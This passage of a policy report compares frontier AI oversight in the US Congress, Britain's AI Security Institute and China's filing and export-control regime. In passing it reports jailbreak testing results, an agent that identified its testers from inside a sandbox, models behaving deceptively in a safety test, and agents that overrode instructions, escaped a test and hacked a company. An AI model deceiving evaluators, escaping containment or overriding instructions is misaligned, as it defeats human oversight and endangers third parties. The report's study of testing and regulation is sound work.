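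Of the four, the Senate draft would give Washington the most power. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The draft would let officials act before the public could use a model, which no state law does. It would stop short of full licensing, since a company would need no permission unless officials objected.

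Other members of Congress want to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would instead make those who build or operate AI agents liable in court for hacking incidents.

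### The Democratic majorities and the president's veto

These disputes don't follow party lines. Democratic governors vetoed California's first bill and narrowed New York's law, while a Republican legislator in Utah is opposing a Republican White House to defend his state's right to regulate. Cruz and Thune are considering giving the federal government the power to block models, which would go well beyond the president's voluntary review. Most of the serious bills have sponsors from both parties, and the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has co-chairs from both.

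In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena AI companies without the president's agreement. Their majorities make a blanket ban on state AI laws unlikely to pass. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House.

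Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Floor preemption may unite Democrats, but it offers the White House little of the uniformity it wants, and losing Obernolte would make Republican votes harder to get.

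A compromise could still combine the national standard Trump wants with the binding safety duties Democrats want. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted that this would satisfy their voters. Democrats also have to settle whether to create a special House panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against because it would take work away from them.

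On 1 December Fiefia and Butler debated preemption in Washington with Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group. Schruers argued that companies need harmonised rules and that differing rules burden small businesses most. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia and Butler didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, and that Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be.

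Three days later, AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption. The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January would restrict chip exports to China. House leaders of both parties want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

The states can move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins, so any federal bill that overrides them will remove duties companies are already carrying out.

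## Government testing without a dedicated law: the United Kingdom

British officials, like those in California, have no legal right to test a frontier model. AISI's scientists test many anyway, because developers want their help. A developer can't easily judge whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, partly because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* reports that AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI can therefore offer expertise that few companies could hire.

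### Origin, staff and budget

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. It grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months recruiting people able to evaluate frontier models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, and said the institute would test models before and after release.

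Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and gained a team that studies criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said, however, that its work would not change. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* interpreted the new name mainly as an attempt to please the Trump administration, but said that separating catastrophic risks from disputes about bias would make it easier to agree on those risks.

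The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. According to Associated Press figures, its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the US centre. AISI may soon have more money, though it will get only part of the £500 million provided in the latest Budget. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that sum is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

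AISI's extra money pays for skilled staff and computing power, but the US centre has the advantage of belonging to a government that can stop American companies from supplying their models to anyone abroad, including AISI.

### What AISI tests and publishes

AISI measures what a model could do for an attacker and how well the developer's safeguards work. In its cyber tests, a model tries to break into practice systems to find hidden data, or carries out a simulated multi-step attack. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found continued improvement at finding hidden data and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The model did better with more computing resources, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI gave it explicit instructions and access to the target system, so the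 results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company unaided.

AISI also tracks how fast these abilities grow. It found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If AI could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a year, it could complete tasks of almost three hours by the end at the slower rate, and more than five hours if the length doubled every five months.

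AISI's staff test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to DIGIT. Staff could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts.

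Testers also have to contain agents, which act on a computer by themselves. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. In April 2026, AISI disclosed that despite the precautions, the agent had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

AISI publishes general trends, research methods and a few evaluations of named models, such as Mythos Preview. It kept the 22 models in the jailbreak tests anonymous. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. But protection varies between companies, and a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell from anonymous results which company's safeguards are weak. OpenAI and Anthropic complain that the British and American institutes use different tests.

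### What happens when AISI finds a problem

AISI works with the developer to fix weaknesses before a model is widely used, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It can also alert ministers. After the Mythos Preview tests, ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming capable of work that previously required rare expertise.

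If a developer ignores a finding, AISI can't order a fix, delay a release or impose a fine. This year, AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved deceptively in a routine test without being told to. Both companies replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use, and Anthropic noted that its usual safeguards had been off. Anthropic also began an internal review, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. AISI agreed that the circumstances were very specific, but it had not expected that degree of deception. The companies decided what to do next, whereas in the EU a similar finding by the AI Office could lead to an order to restrict the model.

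AISI's accountability to Parliament is also imperfect. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee of MPs had asked to meet AISI in July and waited almost two months for a date, which members could not make.

### When a developer refuses access

Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed in November 2023 to submit models for government tests before release. Within months there were reports that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) could not get access to some of the models, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2024, a committee of MPs wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that didn't cooperate, according to wired-gov.

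A more serious case came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, without letting AISI test it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for this. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

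The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. But later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

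A legal right to test models would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that merely found the tests inconvenient would probably comply. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it had no British sales to lose. If the US government forbade access, a developer would have to choose between breaking American export rules and leaving the British market, and would almost certainly leave. Good relations can achieve more than legal powers here. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, while the EU waited months for access to Mythos, though the Commission could not yet enforce its rules.

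### The bill promised in 2024

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In November 2024, Kyle said he would legislate within a year. The government then told MPs it agreed that an AI-specific law was necessary, and promised to consult on the details shortly and to put AISI on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

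In February 2025, Kyle still said that the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory and that Trump would not object. That month, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the science minister whether American criticism explained the delay.

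The government's public position then changed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows. Her reply did not answer the question, because the promised law was about the few companies that build frontier models, and no existing regulator can test those models before release. By December 2025, MPs knew there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session.

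Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, but did not revive the bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to go much further without government backing.

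### What two parliamentary committees proposed

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel and made up of members of both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single independent regulator. Stricter duties would apply to riskier systems, and some would need approval before use. The committee also wanted to ban certain uses, such as subliminal techniques, and to ban the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A public consultation would settle the details of the bans.

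The committee based its case partly on a gap in the law. British rules mostly apply once someone uses an AI system, so they put more responsibility on users than on designers. Regulators can't test a model before release or block it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that AISI has no statutory power. Witnesses had also described models whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, and the committee cited the OpenAI incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI can override instructions, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* explains.

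Not all the evidence supported a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That is a fair point about personal data, but it doesn't address models that help with cyberattacks. The government missed the deadline for replying to the report, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

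The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session, aimed more directly at frontier developers. It also wants a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps the committee found in current safeguards, including the lack of any duty to report incidents or near misses.

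Developers told this committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds, and each judges for itself whether it has met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up.

The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The separation seems sensible because a company may show less to testers who can also fine it. But the regulator would need some technical experts of its own, and AISI already competes with rich companies for them.

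### The letter of 29 November and the Cabinet committee

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, though they called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, they were also highly uncertain about their main conclusion, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

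They were firmer about existing protections. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", they wrote, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that they also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof could act too late, but the absence of such signs would also be only weak evidence against the warning.

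Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and read parts of it, including the part about uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and could start to cause significant harm. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue AI's benefits and manage its risks. He admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

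### The cyber laws that reach AI

Burnham also told the MPs that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. Using AI to break into a computer is already an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. But the Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, so it is poorly suited to cases where a model breaks into a system that its developer never meant it to access.

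The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would therefore cover some of the data centres where AI runs and many of the likely targets of AI-enabled attacks, but it would not require frontier models to be tested before release. It doesn't yet cover government services, including those of the department that had just been attacked, though ministers will propose an amendment committing them to review that exclusion.

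Some campaigners see the bill as a quick way to regulate AI itself. Speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for AI safeguards in the bill, licences for advanced AI and a statutory basis for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

### Legislate now or negotiate first

Narayan has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argues that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thinks this overstates the law. Training on unlicensed material can lead to a civil lawsuit by the owners but is unlikely to be a crime (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training in Britain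 would not affect models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

Burnham's better argument for negotiating first is that risks from frontier AI cross borders and nearly all the companies concerned are abroad. He told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. But Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, so Britain could wait a long time for an agreement that includes the United States.

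The business committee says that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It also says that regulation would not reduce growth. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it expects more firms to adopt AI if they trust the protections. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

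These positions overlap more than they appear to in the public argument. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a binding international treaty on superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Burnham accepts that the existing approach may not always be enough, and that the world can't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. National security officials worry more narrowly that AISI will lose access to the best models, and the Cabinet Office has ordered an urgent assessment of that risk. A confrontation with Washington over a new law could increase it.

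For now, the government has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their negotiating priorities and milestones for the G20 within three months.

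## Filing, security assessment and state standards: China

In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until officials have questioned the chatbot and accepted the company's filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this process. British officials, by contrast, can test a model only if its developer agrees. As far as outsiders can tell, CAC officials look mainly at the content of a model's answers and much less at whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

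### From filing to launch

The Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but don't describe the procedure in any detail. Much of what outsiders know comes from lawyers who have guided companies through it. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with several of them in spring 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and said that the procedure kept changing, but the main steps were these:

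1. The developer files its algorithm, with details of the company, how the algorithm works and the company's own security assessment. Lawyers call this step largely a formality. It comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch.
2. For a generative model open to the public, the developer then makes a second and much harder filing. It hands over a report on its own safety tests, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, the user agreement and its rules for labelling training data.
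3. The developer creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC. Officials, or agencies working for them, question the model. If they dislike the results, the developer retrains the model and they test it again.
4. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the name of the service.

The company must then display the model's name and filing number where users can see them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the local office.

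The available estimates of how long the filings take come from firms that advise applicants. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates two to five months or more for the algorithm filing and three to six months for the generative AI filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives a shorter estimate of up to 40 working days for the algorithm filing. If a company has to finish one filing before starting the other, it could wait from five months to almost a year.

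The CAC had accepted 190 generative AI services by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 796 for the end of February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868 services, plus 530 registered apps. The CAC doesn't publish rejections, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

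According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take an unfiled service offline, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. Companion chatbots that imitate people also need a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users.

Scholars disagree about whether the filing process amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The test accounts and repeated retraining support Sheehan's view. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't formally fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, but it may have to keep doing so for a long time.

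### What the national standard tests

The tests follow a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it.

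The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as the rights to privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

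A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them at least monthly. Assessors then ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

Assessors use two other sets of questions to test refusals, sampling at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set, which it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those in the second, which it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

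The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

A developer that writes its own test questions could make them easy, which is one reason for officials to run their own tests. The Georgetown University researchers who translated the standard question how well the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

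### Content control and dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about hacking, biological weapons or a model escaping human control. An answer that explained how to make a pathogen would presumably fail under "endangering national security" or as content that other laws prohibit. That would test a single answer, whereas AISI's cyber evaluations measure how far a model can get in a simulated attack when it has tools and time.

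The 90% pass mark also suits tests for objectionable content better than tests for dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that insults people from a particular province in one answer out of 20 is a nuisance, but a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent could kill many people.

The industry ministry's newer project has much the same focus. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies in July to help build a safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. It will add stress tests against jailbreaks. These tests also matter for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker usually has to get past a model's refusals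 to use them.

Officials have started to discuss capability more directly. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The draft export controls of October name specific cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent has since removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot has done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The companies may have had other reasons, but the draft controls seem to have affected the cyber abilities of Chinese models more visibly than three years of filing.

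### Loss of control in official texts

Chinese authorities have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, mostly in documents that oblige nobody to do anything.

| Text | What it contains on control | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | No |
| Second version, September 2025 | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | No |
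| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Stronger AI risk monitoring and supervision, without naming loss of control | Yes, but its AI article gives developers no specific duties |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Mostly through standards and filing rules still to come |
| Industry ministry's benchmark, July 2026 | Human oversight of tests, but no separate category for loss of control | No, still being built |
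| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Not legally |
| Mandatory agent standard, drafting approved July 2026 | Agents that exceed their permissions, misuse tools or depart from the user's intent | Only once it is final |
| Third version of the framework, September 2026 | Risks from agents and robots | No |

The first framework said nobody could rule out AI developing self-awareness and competing with humans for control. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Neither text is legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the third version isn't mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising products.

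The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The policy also aims for 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, although the binding safety rules are still unfinished.

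The mandatory standard should supply some of those rules. China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre are leading the drafting under the CAC, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). Regulators would use the standard for supervision, testing and market access. It will cover only agents that companies offer to the public.

Officials are also working on ways to identify AI agents. In June the market regulator released a seven-part standard that includes identity codes for agents, according to Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). Such a code could help investigators find the operator of an agent that broke into a company's systems, unless the operator had removed the code.

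Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai created no legal duty either, but officials pay close attention to his wording. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes his call for AI to "always remain under human control". Three months later, the Commerce Ministry cited keeping AI under human control as one reason for the export controls.

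### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's export control list. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

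The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on what the state classifies as "core data", and high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need licences for tools that find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and several kinds of agent technology. None of the AI items Akin lists concerns biological weapons.

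For frontier developers, the most important item is the core technology of large models, such as weights, source code and architecture. A model would need a licence if it used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", but both law firms list such data as a separate ground for control.

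The compute threshold is the same as California's, and no released Chinese model appears to have reached it. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, while four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. Models this large can be trained with relatively little compute because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, training a 2-trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, operations. That is below even the EU's threshold, but the model would still need a Chinese export licence.

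The top-ten test is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it handles worldwide, and the draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking.

What a company must do also depends on how the model leaves China, as a Commerce Ministry Q&A (2026) explains:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
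|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, an API (a connection for other software) or a small version on a device | Not a technology export |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Already public through open-source release | Exempt |

Under the Chinese draft, DeepSeek could keep serving customers abroad from its own servers in China even if the ministry refused it a licence to hand over the weights. The US Commerce Department did almost the opposite in June, when it counted foreign customers' access to Anthropic's models as an export.

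The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of any listed technology in advance, including exports already under way, and to judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

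Registration doesn't seem to have delayed companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by 22 October and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which also assured companies that they could carry on commercialising their models "as usual". The government had an obvious interest in publicising two quick successes.

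### Which ministry does what

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| CAC | Filing, security assessments, safety frameworks, the mandatory agent standard |
| Industry ministry | Ethics reviews, the safety benchmark, part of the agent policy |
| NDRC | Economic planning, part of the agent policy, new safety standards and ethical guidelines |
| Commerce and science ministries | The export control list |
| Market regulator | National standards, including identity codes for agents |
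| Ministry of State Security | Warnings about threats, including from American models |
| Foreign Ministry | International talks on AI |

These roles overlap, especially on safety tests, which the CAC, the industry ministry and the NDRC are all developing in some form. They also overlap on takeovers. ChinaTalk reports that when Meta agreed to buy the AI agent start-up Manus, the Commerce Ministry examined the deal and an NDRC-led security review then reversed it. The October announcement would let the Commerce Ministry handle similar cases through export licences.

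In July the centre building the industry ministry's benchmark said that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. The centre had helped draft the national standard a year earlier, so it may only have meant that the CAC's tests needed updating, though the statement could also be read as criticism of those tests and a sign of rivalry between the ministry and the CAC.

Disagreements between regulators and industry are better documented. The CAC's draft measures of April 2023 would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch and to use only "true and accurate" training data. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and government research institutes objected, and the CAC weakened both requirements within three months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to reduce the cost of compliance, after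 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings. In 2026 the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) before proposing export limits, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

There is much less evidence of disagreement between ministries. Ministries often publish important AI rules jointly, so outsiders see the agreed text but not who wanted stricter or looser terms. The May policy's mix of adoption targets and safety duties could be a compromise between the NDRC and the CAC, or all three authors could have wanted both.

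Open-weight models are the most likely subject of a real dispute. Xi encouraged open source in his July speech, and the Commerce Ministry promises almost immediate licences for it, but the latest safety framework calls for stronger management of open-source safety. Companies are also becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, although Qwen had been among the world's most downloaded open-weight families. Commercial reasons or pressure from Beijing could explain that decision.

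### The debate over a general AI law

China has no single AI law comparable to the EU's. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in its 2025 plan it promised only to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI. Legal scholars also published their own drafts, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would have required permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses and products.

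The case for waiting to pass a general law is that separate measures are quick to write and easy to replace. The CAC turned its 2023 draft into final rules in three months, and the safety framework is already in its third version. A general law would take longer and might set definitions that soon go out of date, as compute thresholds in other countries have begun to do. But China's separate measures focus on services, content and exports, and a general law could give one authority a clear duty, which none has now, to examine a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

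The idea of a general AI law returned in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. But research is an early stage, and Sun was speaking to a foreign audience. The statement doesn't show which ministries support a general law or what they would put in it.

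### Open-weight models and models kept inside the company

A company that puts an open-weight model online for the Chinese public has to make the full generative AI filing if it fine-tunes the model or runs it independently, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. For example, a Shanghai company that adapts Qwen to answer patients' questions can't rely on Alibaba's filing. In the EU, the same company would probably not count as the provider of a new model, because adapting Qwen would take far less than a third of the compute used to train it.

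The filing rules do little about people who download a model for private use, or about anyone abroad. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The rules did not require those hackers to file because they offered no service to the Chinese public.

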